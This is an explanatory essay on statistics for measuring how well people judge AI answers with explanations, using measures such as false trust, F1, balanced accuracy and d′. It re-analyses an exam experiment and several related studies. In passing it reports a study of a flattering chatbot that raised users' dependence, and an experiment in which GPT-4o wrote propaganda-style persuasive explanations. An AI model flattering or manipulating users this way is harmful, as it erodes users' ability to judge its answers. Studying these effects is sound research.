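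| Explanation | Called helpful? | Judgments | AI answers wrong (%) | H (%) | F (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Yes | 166 | 49.4 | 78.6 | 59.8 | 0.54 |
| One-sided | No | 34 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| Two-sided | Yes | 139 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 0.72 |
| Two-sided | No | 53 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.05 |
| Summary | Yes | 128 | 48.4 | 83.3 | 71.0 | 0.41 |
| Summary | No | 72 | 52.8 | 32.4 | 18.4 | 0.44 |
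| Trace | Yes | 113 | 45.1 | 88.7 | 84.3 | 0.20 |
| Trace | No | 87 | 56.3 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 0.82 |

When people called a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, but they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they called it unhelpful. The pattern reversed with two-sided explanations, and people could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they found the explanation unhelpful.

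People rated the explanations after judging the AI answer, so the ratings may partly result from those judgments. The ratings therefore don't establish that helpful-looking traces mislead people or that helpful-looking two-sided explanations inform them. The counts behind the table fit this concern. People who had accepted the answer called the trace helpful 76% of the time, about the same as for two-sided explanations (75%). Among people who had rejected the answer, only 21% called the trace helpful, against 68% for two-sided explanations. The trace's low rating thus comes almost entirely from people who had decided that the answer was wrong. They may have been reluctant to credit reasoning that led to an answer they thought was wrong, or they may have rejected the answer because they couldn't follow the trace, and the ratings fit both possibilities.

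Sorting judgments by a later helpfulness rating can also distort d′. Suppose people accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and call a trace helpful when they accepted the answer and unhelpful when they rejected it. H and F are both 100% among the "helpful" judgments and both 0% among the "unhelpful" ones. Neither group of judgments shows any ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, even though these people are fairly good at it.

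Traces that people called unhelpful also led to wrong answers more often (56.3%) than those they called helpful (45.1%). Palod and colleagues warn that people who distrust an unhelpful trace will often be right for this reason alone. This can explain only a small part of the result, because someone who rejected the same number of answers at random would have been right about 52% of the time, while participants were right 66.7% of the time. But the problems may have differed in other ways. If some wrong answers came with visibly muddled traces, people could have found those traces unhelpful and also easily seen that the answers were wrong.

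The gap in d′ between helpful and unhelpful ratings could also be due to chance. For both traces and two-sided explanations, it is only about one and a half standard errors, even on the generous assumption that one person's eight judgments are independent. To test whether a trace that seems helpful makes people judge worse, researchers could randomly give some participants a tidier version of the same trace. They could also have half the participants rate the explanation before judging the answer, to see how much the judgment affects the rating.

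### What ratings are good for

Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside performance measures, and using both can reveal problems that neither would alone. In the exam experiment, one-sided explanations had both the highest share of helpful ratings and the highest F. A developer who saw only the ratings would probably keep these explanations, and one who saw only F would not know that users might object to losing them.

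Ratings can also help find confusing text. People may not know whether an explanation improved their judgment, but they usually know when they are lost. If most readers of a trace say it did not help them understand the answer, it is worth finding out where they gave up, and open questions are better for this than a score. When Müller asked people to describe what the AI had seen in the railway scenes, 94% of their descriptions of the closest-matching pictures mentioned where the person was relative to the tracks, but only 56% mentioned what the person was doing. A designer who wanted users to notice actions would learn more from these descriptions than from an average rating.

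Finally, ratings may help predict whether people will use a tool. This matters because an explanation cannot improve decisions if people avoid the system or switch the explanation off. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that people rated a flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. But stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, and four linked explanations to being more willing to act on the AI's advice, but the explanations made no detectable difference to how much of the advice people accepted.

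## Perceived correctness, accuracy and false trust

Researchers who count right and wrong judgments instead of asking for ratings must turn the counts into a score. Perceived correctness, judgment accuracy and false trust are all calculated from the same four counts and all depend on how often the AI is right, but they can rank the same explanations differently.

### The formulas

Let $p$ be AI accuracy, with $H$ and $F$ still the shares of correct and wrong AI answers that a person accepts. Perceived correctness is the sum of the two kinds of acceptance:

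$$P = pH + (1-p)F$$

False trust is the part of this sum that comes from wrong answers:

$$T = \frac{(1-p)F}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

Judgment accuracy adds up the correct answers that the person accepted and the wrong ones that the person rejected:

$$A = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

For the invented person in the first section, these formulas give the same scores as the counts did.

If accepting an answer counts as predicting that it is correct, then in machine learning terms $H$ is recall and $1-T$ is precision. What statisticians know about precision and accuracy therefore also applies to people judging AI answers. For instance, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two kinds of case, and here the weights are $p$ for correct answers and $1-p$ for wrong ones.

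It helps to know what people would score if they never looked at the answers:

| Strategy | Perceived correctness | Judgment accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Reject everything | 0% | $1-p$ | undefined |
| Accept a share $a$ at random | $a$ | $(1-p) + (2p-1)a$ | $1-p$ |

Someone who accepts every answer has the same false trust, on average, as someone who accepts one answer in ten at random. Palod and colleagues are right that the measure favours caution, since a person who accepts only one answer, which happens to be correct, scores 0%. They also remark that a person who rejected every answer would have the lowest false trust, but that person would have no score because the formula would divide zero by zero.

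Caution can lower false trust even when judgment accuracy stays the same. Suppose half of the AI answers are correct. One person accepts 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and another accepts 90% and 70%. Both are right in 60% of their judgments, but the first has a false trust of 25% and the second 44%. Writing false trust as odds shows why:

$$\frac{T}{1-T} = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F}{H}$$

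For a given AI, false trust depends only on the ratio of $F$ to $H$. An explanation that makes people accept more wrong answers can therefore lower false trust if it raises $H$ by a larger proportion than $F$.

### False trust in the exam experiment

This happened in the exam experiment. The table shows the published scores, with the ratio of $F$ to $H$ added.

| Group | Perceived correctness (%) | Judgment accuracy (%) | False trust (%) | $F/H$ |
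|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 0.90 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 | 0.78 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 56.2 | 43.6 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5 | 60.4 | 41.9 | 0.72 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3 | 60.4 | 40.9 | 0.69 |

People who read one-sided explanations accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% in the answer-only group. Yet their false trust was 3.4 points lower, because they also accepted many more of the correct answers.

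In Palod and colleagues' table, every kind of explanation had lower false trust and higher judgment accuracy than the answer alone. The text of the paper doesn't match these results. In the introduction, they write that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer significantly increased false trust compared with the answer-only group. Later they write that only two-sided explanations brought false trust below that group's level while keeping accuracy up.

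They may have meant $F$ by "false trust", but even then the claim is only partly right. One-sided explanations did raise $F$, while traces left it almost unchanged and summaries improved both $F$ and $H$.

Palod and colleagues do acknowledge in a footnote that the answer-only group had the highest false trust. They believe these participants knew too little to tell correct answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. This is very plausible, because when half of the answers are wrong, people who can't tell the difference will have a false trust of about 50% however many answers they accept, and this group's was 47.3%. But if Palod and colleagues are right, this counts against the claim in the introduction. A group that is nearly guessing has about as much false trust as ignorance can produce, and people who saw explanations had somewhat less.

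The finding about two-sided explanations still holds, since that group had both the lowest false trust and the lowest $F$. The warning about one-sided explanations also holds if it is about $F$. The evidence doesn't support the same warning about traces and summaries.

Perceived correctness is even less informative. It was 57.3% in both the answer-only group, which had the highest false trust, and the two-sided group, which had the lowest. The percentages are consistent with people in each group accepting 110 of 192 answers, of which 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 in the two-sided group. Both groups were equally close to accepting half of the answers, the share that was correct, yet Palod and colleagues count this closeness in favour of two-sided explanations.

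To judge every AI answer correctly, a person must accept as many answers as the AI gets right, but accepting that number doesn't ensure good judgments. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its answers. The person makes 10 correct judgments if those are the 7 correct answers, but only 4 if the person accepts all 3 wrong answers and rejects 3 correct ones.

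### When the AI is usually right

The formulas show how the groups in the exam experiment would score with a better AI if $H$ and $F$ stayed the same. People might behave differently, but holding $H$ and $F$ fixed shows the arithmetic effect without any change in behaviour. The figures below are calculated from the published $H$ and $F$, so some differ slightly from the published judgment accuracy.

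| Group | Accuracy, $p$ = 50% | Accuracy, $p$ = 90% | False trust, $p$ = 50% | False trust, $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.1 | 58.9 | 47.3 | 9.1 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0 | 70.8 | 43.9 | 8.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 57.5 | 64.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.5 | 72.1 | 41.9 | 7.4 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4 | 66.2 | 40.9 | 7.1 |
| Accepting everything | 50.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |

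With the better AI, one-sided explanations overtake two-sided ones in judgment accuracy by more than four points. The readers are no better or worse at spotting mistakes than before. People with one-sided explanations accepted 6.3 points more of the correct answers and 11.1 points more of the wrong ones. When the two kinds of answer are equally common, the extra mistakes outweigh the extra successes. When correct answers are nine times as common, the successes outweigh the mistakes. The two explanations tie when

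$$p = \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta H + \Delta F} = \frac{11.1}{6.3 + 11.1} \approx 0.64$$

where $\Delta H$ and $\Delta F$ are the differences between the groups. At that point both groups would be right in about 62% of their judgments, which is already less than the 64% they would get by accepting everything.

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accepting every answer beats the best group by 18 points. A company that cared only about judgment accuracy would have no reason to ask these people to judge the answers. That could be the right decision, but it assumes that accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a correct one.

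The groups rank in the same order on false trust whatever the AI's accuracy, because the ratio of $F$ to $H$ doesn't change. But as accuracy rises, the scores shrink and get closer together. The gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations falls from 3.0 points to 0.9. Someone who saw only that both scores were under 10% might conclude that neither group had a problem with wrong answers, even though readers of one-sided explanations would still be accepting 58% of the wrong answers they saw.

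False trust scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how often the AI is correct. Baygin and colleagues calculate the precision of a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. Its precision is 88.9% if half of the cases are positive, but 0.8% if one in a thousand is. Similarly, if a person accepts 80% of correct AI answers and 10% of wrong ones, false trust would be 11% with an AI that is correct half the time and over 99% with one that is correct once in a thousand answers. Yet the person tells correct answers from wrong ones equally well with both.

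The same problem can arise within a single experiment. Among exam participants who said they knew the answer immediately, false trust was between 21.4% and 33.3%, depending on the group. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, it was between 43.9% and 54.3%. People who know the answer are surely better at catching mistakes, but their false trust would be lower even without any difference in skill if the AI did better on the problems they knew. This is possible because correct and wrong AI answers were evenly split across each participant's eight problems, but not necessarily among the ones the participant found familiar.

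These figures only partly support Palod and colleagues' claim that two-sided explanations help the most, and lead to the least false trust, when people are not confident that they can solve the problem. The claim holds for people who thought they might solve it with more time, whose false trust was 35.7% with two-sided explanations and 37.3% to 51.0% in the other groups. Among those who said they could not solve it, however, people who read the trace had the lowest false trust (43.9%, against 45.9% with two-sided explanations) and were also right slightly more often.

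### Accuracy gained by deference

If an AI is right more than half the time, people can become more accurate just by accepting more of its answers. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with the formula for random acceptance above. When people can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds $2p-1$ points of accuracy, on average. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting ten points more of its answers adds five points of accuracy. In the exam experiment, the AI was right half the time, so accepting more answers would add nothing, and deference alone can't explain why the groups with explanations were more accurate.

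In another of their examples, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people without explanations accept half of its answers at random, so half of their decisions are right. Two kinds of explanation each raise this judgment accuracy to 60%. With one kind, people accept only 30% of the answers, all of them correct. With the other, they accept 90% and reject only correct answers. The first group therefore accepts 43% of correct answers ($H$) and 0% of wrong ones ($F$), while the second accepts 86% of correct answers and 100% of wrong ones.

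Two early experiments on explanations appear to conflict, probably in large part because of deference to the AI. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the experiment with fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier. On their own, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy to 61.9%, and also seeing the most important words highlighted in darker or lighter shades raised it to 72.5%.

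In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, people predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year, using census data such as age and occupation. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people alone were right about 63% to 65% of the time. Showing people a chart of how much each fact contributed to the AI's prediction did not detectably change the accuracy of their final decisions, which was, if anything, slightly lower with the chart.

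Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations in Lai and Tan's earlier experiment did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones. Participants became more willing to accept predictions whether or not they were right, which was enough to make them more accurate because the AI was so much better than they were.

The published numbers support this reading. With highlighted words, people followed 78.7% of the AI's predictions. Someone who followed that many at random would be right

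$$0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.787 \approx 71\%$$

of the time, and the participants were right 72.5% of the time. Solving the formulas for $H$ and $F$ gives about 79% and 74%, so they followed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones.

Random highlights also made people follow the AI more, though less than the real ones did (73.4% against 78.7%). Lai and Tan took the difference as a sign that people can get valuable information from the real highlights, but the real highlights could simply be more persuasive. Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the AI was right only about 50% of the time. That was a reason to ignore the AI, but these participants followed it more than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. They also did significantly better, because the AI was in fact very good.

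The contrast between the two experiments is less clear than it seems. Only nine people saw explanations in the income experiment, compared with 80 in each group of the hotel experiment, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. The explanations in the income experiment also didn't make people follow the AI more often, so they couldn't have raised accuracy that way. The difference in AI accuracy explains why persuasive explanations would have helped less in the income experiment, but it can't explain why the explanations there were less persuasive.

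Accuracy can also stay the same when people's behaviour changes for the better. In a related experiment with 72 people, Zhang and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence in each prediction. These participants switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. They had already agreed with most of the high-confidence predictions. When its confidence was low, they tended to do badly too, so relying on their own judgment didn't help.

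A much larger recent experiment shows that a real gain in accuracy can come almost entirely from deference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only this advice decided correctly 61.8% of the time. The figure was 63.9% with a written explanation, and 66.9% when people also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, each with its own explanation.

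The first of these groups accepted 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, while the last accepted 77.4% and 64.6%. Overall, the last group accepted about nine points more of the advice. Choosing that extra advice at random would have raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and the actual difference was 5.1. False trust, calculated from the published shares, was 21.7% in both groups. Accepting all the advice would have given 75% accuracy, which none of the groups reached.

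Mishra and colleagues report that the explanations increased "appropriate reliance," which they define as making the right final decision. They warn against taking this to mean that people had learned when to rely on the AI, although the term suggests it.

Their experiment also shows how much harm an accuracy score can hide. For half of the cars, the AI reached the same conclusion from the photographs as from the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that this agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When people could see that the two assessments agreed, their accuracy rose by 3.8 points. They accepted more of the correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%), but also more of the wrong advice (75.0% instead of 62.5%).

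Deferring more to the AI improves people's decisions when they are worse at the task than the AI and can't check its answers. But in that case, telling them how often the AI is right might help as much as an explanation. It did in the hotel experiment, where people who were told that the AI was 87% accurate reached 74.6% accuracy themselves. The improvement also lasts only as long as the AI stays better at the task than they are.

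### Why F1 and F0.5 don't solve the problem

Some researchers combine precision and recall into one number. The usual choice is the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. It belongs to a family of scores in which $\beta$ sets how much weight recall gets:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,pH}{pH + (1-p)F + \beta^2 p}$$

$F_\beta$ is unrelated to $F$, the share of wrong answers that people accept. F1 uses $\beta = 1$. Palod and colleagues also report F0.5, which gives precision more weight, because in some settings accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

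The F1 scores in the exam experiment range from 0.569 for the answer-only group to 0.658 for people who read the trace. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 0.667, more than any group did. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that the same strategy scores 0.82 with an AI that is right 70% of the time.

Accepting every answer scores so well because F1 gives no credit for rejecting a wrong one. *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, a 2015 critique of these scores, lists this among their flaws, noting that the number of correct rejections can change arbitrarily without affecting the result. If the exam experiment had included a hundred absurd AI answers that everyone rejected, judgment accuracy would have gone up, but F1 would have stayed the same. False trust would also have stayed the same, because it doesn't count rejected answers.

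F1 also doesn't necessarily balance precision and recall. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) warns that, in extreme cases, ranking by F1 can match the ranking by one of the two. In the exam experiment, F1 and recall give the same ranking, with the trace first, followed by one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations, the summary and the answer alone. Ranking by precision would put two-sided explanations first and one-sided explanations third.

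F0.5 looks better suited to the task, and two-sided explanations have the highest published score, 0.606. But the trace's published score of 0.589 appears to be a mistake, because its published precision of 57.9% and recall of 76.0% give 0.608. The difference between 0.608 and 0.606 is far too small to matter, so with the corrected score two-sided explanations have no clear lead.

The extra weight on precision also makes little difference when the AI is usually right. If $H$ and $F$ stayed the same and the AI were right 90% of the time, precision would be 92.0% with one-sided explanations and 92.9% with two-sided ones. Recall would still be more than six points higher with one-sided explanations, so they would score higher on F0.5 (0.877 against 0.864). Accepting every AI decision would score higher than either, at 0.918.

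Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it is high only if all four confusion-matrix counts are good. For AI answers, it is the correlation between whether an answer is correct and whether the person accepts it. People who accept answers at random score about zero, however many they accept, which is a clear improvement on F1. But the score still depends on the AI's accuracy. With $H$ and $F$ unchanged, the score for two-sided explanations would fall from 0.21 to 0.13 if the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%.

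*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by averaging $H$ and $1-F$ with equal weight. The paper is about choosing automatic systems to check the output of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. In one of its cases, only 8.3% of the outputs broke the rules. The first checker caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the acceptable outputs, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. F1 and ordinary accuracy favoured the second checker, but balanced accuracy favoured the first. Balanced accuracy equals judgment accuracy when half of the answers are wrong, as in the exam experiment.

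## Telling better discrimination from greater willingness to accept

Balanced accuracy depends on how readily people accept the AI's answers, though not on how often the AI is right. Suppose someone accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 69%. If this person becomes more trusting, but no better or worse at telling the answers apart, they might accept 93% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy would then fall to 62%, as if they had become less skilled. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by measuring separately how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general.

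### Two curves and a threshold

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) introduces signal detection theory with the example of a radar operator who must pick out enemy warships from the dots on a screen. The warships are the signal and everything else is noise. When people judge AI answers, the correct answers are the signal and the wrong ones are the noise.

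The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less convincing to the person judging it, and that the person accepts it if it seems convincing enough. Correct answers seem more convincing on average, but a correct answer may come with a clumsy derivation, and a wrong one with a tidy derivation that hides a sign error. If we plot how convincing the correct answers seem, the theory predicts a bell curve. The wrong answers form another bell curve, further to the left but overlapping the first.

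The person's threshold is a vertical line through both curves. H is the share of correct answers to the right of the line, and F is the share of wrong answers to the right of it.

An explanation can move the curves apart, which means people are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It can also lower people's threshold for accepting an answer, which raises both H and F. Both rates also rise if the explanation makes every answer look more convincing by the same amount. The theory treats this as a lower threshold too, because researchers cannot distinguish the two changes using H and F.

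### Calculating d′ and c

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. When c is zero, people are as likely to reject a correct answer as to accept a wrong one. When it is negative, they accept more readily.

Nobody can see the curves, but H and F are enough to work out both numbers if the curves are normal distributions of equal width:

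$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -0.5\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. Here $z(H)$ is how far the threshold lies below the centre of the curve for correct answers, and $z(F)$ is how far it lies below the centre of the curve for wrong answers. Subtracting $z(F)$ from $z(H)$ gives the distance between the two centres.

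In the exam experiment, people who read the reasoning trace accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. Since $z(75\%)$ is 0.674 and $z(54\%)$ is 0.100,

$$d' = 0.674 - 0.100 = 0.574, \qquad c = -0.5 \times (0.674 + 0.100) = -0.387.$$

A d′ of 0.57 is low. If we picked one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct one would seem more convincing about 66% of the time. For comparison, Robson and colleagues had 44 professional fingerprint examiners and 44 novices judge whether pairs of very similar prints came from the same finger. The examiners said "same" for 77% of the matching pairs and 12% of the others, which gives a d′ of 1.92. The novices said "same" for 70% and 52%, which gives a d′ of 0.48. The examiners were also more cautious about declaring a match, with a c of 0.22 against the novices' −0.29.

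### The exam experiment recalculated

Palod and colleagues do not report d′ or c, so the values below are calculated from their published H and F. The last column shows what F would have been if each group had kept its own d′ but used the answer-only group's threshold.

| Group | H (%) | F (%) | d′ | c | F at the answer-only threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 54.2 |
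| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 | 48.6 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 | 46.7 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 49.6 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 | 45.9 |

Every group that saw an explanation told correct answers from wrong ones better than the answer-only group did. People who read the trace did about as well as people who read two-sided explanations, and the gap of 0.03 is much too small to be meaningful. The two groups differed in their threshold for accepting an answer. The trace made people more willing to accept, while two-sided explanations left the threshold almost the same as in the answer-only group.

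These results conflict with part of Palod and colleagues' conclusion. They call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative," and write that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With the trace, people accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. If the trace had only been persuasive, it would have lowered the threshold and left d′ at 0.16, and people would have accepted about 68% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones. So the trace seems to have been both persuasive and informative, and the same is true of one-sided explanations to a lesser degree.

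Palod and colleagues still have a good case for two-sided explanations. People who read them had the lowest F, while the trace left F almost unchanged because better discrimination reduced it about as much as a lower threshold raised it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers should therefore prefer two-sided explanations, at least as people used them in this experiment.

But d′ and c suggest a different remedy for the trace, which is to make its readers more cautious, perhaps with a warning or a different payment scheme. If they had been as cautious as the answer-only group, they would have accepted about 46% of wrong answers, roughly the same as with two-sided explanations. Nobody has tested this on these traces, and a warning could also change how people read them, so the last column of the table is only a prediction.

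The pattern does not depend on small inconsistencies in the published figures. If we calculate d′ from the recall figures given elsewhere in the paper instead of from H, we get 0.61 for the trace, 0.54 for two-sided explanations, 0.47 for one-sided explanations, 0.35 for the summary and 0.17 for the answer alone.

### Recommendations that lower the threshold

Researchers who look only at accuracy can miss a change in the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Some themes were absent but suggested by misleading words. The AI help consisted of pregenerated GPT-4 outputs, which were right 70% of the time.

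One group had no help from the AI, and another got a yes-or-no recommendation. A third got the recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was, while a fourth got the recommendation and could explore other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Everyone did ten practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds without it.

The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or d′, but they did differ in their threshold for saying that a theme was present. Without help, people were very reluctant to say so, with an estimated c of 1.16. The recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and adding the chance to explore other interpretations made little difference (a total reduction of 0.21). With the explanation, the reduction was 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without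 help, but they took much longer per decision than people who got only the recommendation (48.5 seconds against 28.9).

The explanation may therefore have lowered the threshold further than the recommendation alone did. The difference between the two reductions, 0.15, is about two and a half times the standard error of either one, though Benk and Miller report no direct test of it. The group with explanations also saw signs of uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment which addition was responsible.

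These values of c differ in meaning from those in the exam experiment. Benk and Miller count a hit when a person finds a theme that is really there, whatever the AI recommended. A person who follows a correct recommendation to say "no theme" has accepted a correct AI answer, but this counts as a correct rejection in their analysis. Benk and Miller therefore found that recommendations made people readier to say there is a theme, which is not quite the same as being readier to agree with the AI.

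Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and point out that in a forensic investigation, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations. That risk is serious, but the participants started out extremely cautious. If themes were present about half the time, lowering the threshold would have moved people closer to the most accurate one. The claim that experts are just as susceptible also needs more evidence. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ and about the same c, but every participant was a layperson.

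### Persuasive explanations

If explanations mainly lower the threshold, more persuasive ones might lower it further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and half predicted whether people's incomes were above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read a neutral explanation, a mildly persuasive one, or an extreme one that the model wrote under instructions to use propaganda and logical fallacies. One extreme explanation describes a young executive as wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph."

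Each participant judged 20 cases after six practice cases, and learned after every case whether they had been right. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not change detectably. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and probably also with a mildly persuasive one. The increase was smaller with the extreme explanations, perhaps because they were too crude to persuade people.

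The extreme explanations made people slower to decide, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. Decision times varied widely between people. Fewer participants beat the AI's accuracy with the two kinds of persuasive explanation (22.5% and 23.8%) than with neutral explanations (31.2%) or none (30.0%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues split the cases by whether the AI was right. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions. They suggest that explanations may have made people less discerning, but a lower threshold for accepting the AI's predictions could also produce this result.

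Suppose people follow 80% of correct predictions and 55% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.72. If they lower their threshold but their d′ stays the same, they might follow 87% of correct predictions and 65% of wrong ones. The increase is larger for wrong predictions because people were already following most of the correct ones. The gap between H and F has narrowed, but people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones as well as before. Marusich and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether d′ fell.

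Experiments with other kinds of explanation do not show a consistent effect on d′ or c. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated both measures for 16 experimental conditions with explanations, using over 50,000 decisions from earlier studies, and found no clear overall pattern when they compared these conditions with AI advice alone. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake hotel reviews, and judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive. Four of the 16 conditions are poor tests of explanations. In three of them, people saw highlights or examples without the AI's prediction, and in the fourth they saw the prediction with a statement of the AI's accuracy.

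### The best threshold

Whether a lower threshold is a mistake depends on how good the AI is. In the hotel-review experiment, where the AI was far more accurate than people, Berger and colleagues found that people could have improved their decisions just by accepting more advice. In the book-review experiment, people and the AI were about equally accurate (88% and 84%) and the threshold was already close to neutral, so better discrimination would have helped more than accepting more advice.

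Berger and colleagues calculate H and F only from cases where the AI contradicts a person's own answer. Across ten datasets without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these cases when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The positive c means that people were reluctant to change their minds. This is compatible with the negative c in the exam experiment, where most participants had not committed to an answer.

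Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give a formula for the threshold that leads to the most correct judgments. With $p$ as AI accuracy, it is

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{d'}$$

If half of the AI answers are correct, the best c is zero. All five groups in the exam experiment were therefore slightly too ready to accept answers, but this reduced their accuracy only a little. At a neutral threshold, people who read the trace would have been right in 61.3% of their judgments instead of 60.5%. Their actual threshold would have been best for an AI that is right about 56% of the time.

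When people are bad at telling correct answers from wrong ones, the best threshold moves a long way as the AI improves. With the trace group's d′ and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the best c is −1.91. People would then accept 99% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, and would be right 75.3% of the time, barely better than if they accepted everything. With the fingerprint examiners' d′ of 1.92, the best c is only −0.57. People would then accept 94% of correct answers but only 35% of wrong ones, and would be right 87% of the time.

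The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. As Maniscalco and colleagues note, the threshold that maximizes accuracy may not be best when some outcomes bring larger rewards than others.

It also describes what people should do, which may differ from what they do. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* notes that people often underuse written information about how common each kind of case is. Telling users that an AI is right 90% of the time may therefore move their threshold less than it should. In any case, c from an experiment where half of the AI answers are wrong is a poor guide to c in everyday use. We can be a little more confident that d′ will carry over if the AI's mistakes are equally hard to spot and people read the explanations with the same care.

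### How the numbers can mislead

The formulas for d′ and c assume that correct and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. This may be false for AI answers. Some wrong answers are absurd and others are very persuasive, so wrong answers could easily vary more than correct ones.

If the two curves differ in width, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Suppose the curve for wrong answers is one and a half times as wide as the curve for correct answers, and its centre is half a standard deviation lower (in units of the narrower curve). A person whose threshold is at the centre of the wrong answers accepts 69% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.50. If the threshold drops by half a standard deviation, the shares become 84% and 63%, and d′ rises to 0.67. The trace group had a lower threshold than the two-sided group, so a wider curve for wrong answers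 could have inflated its d′ relative to the two-sided group's. A wider curve for correct answers would have the opposite effect.

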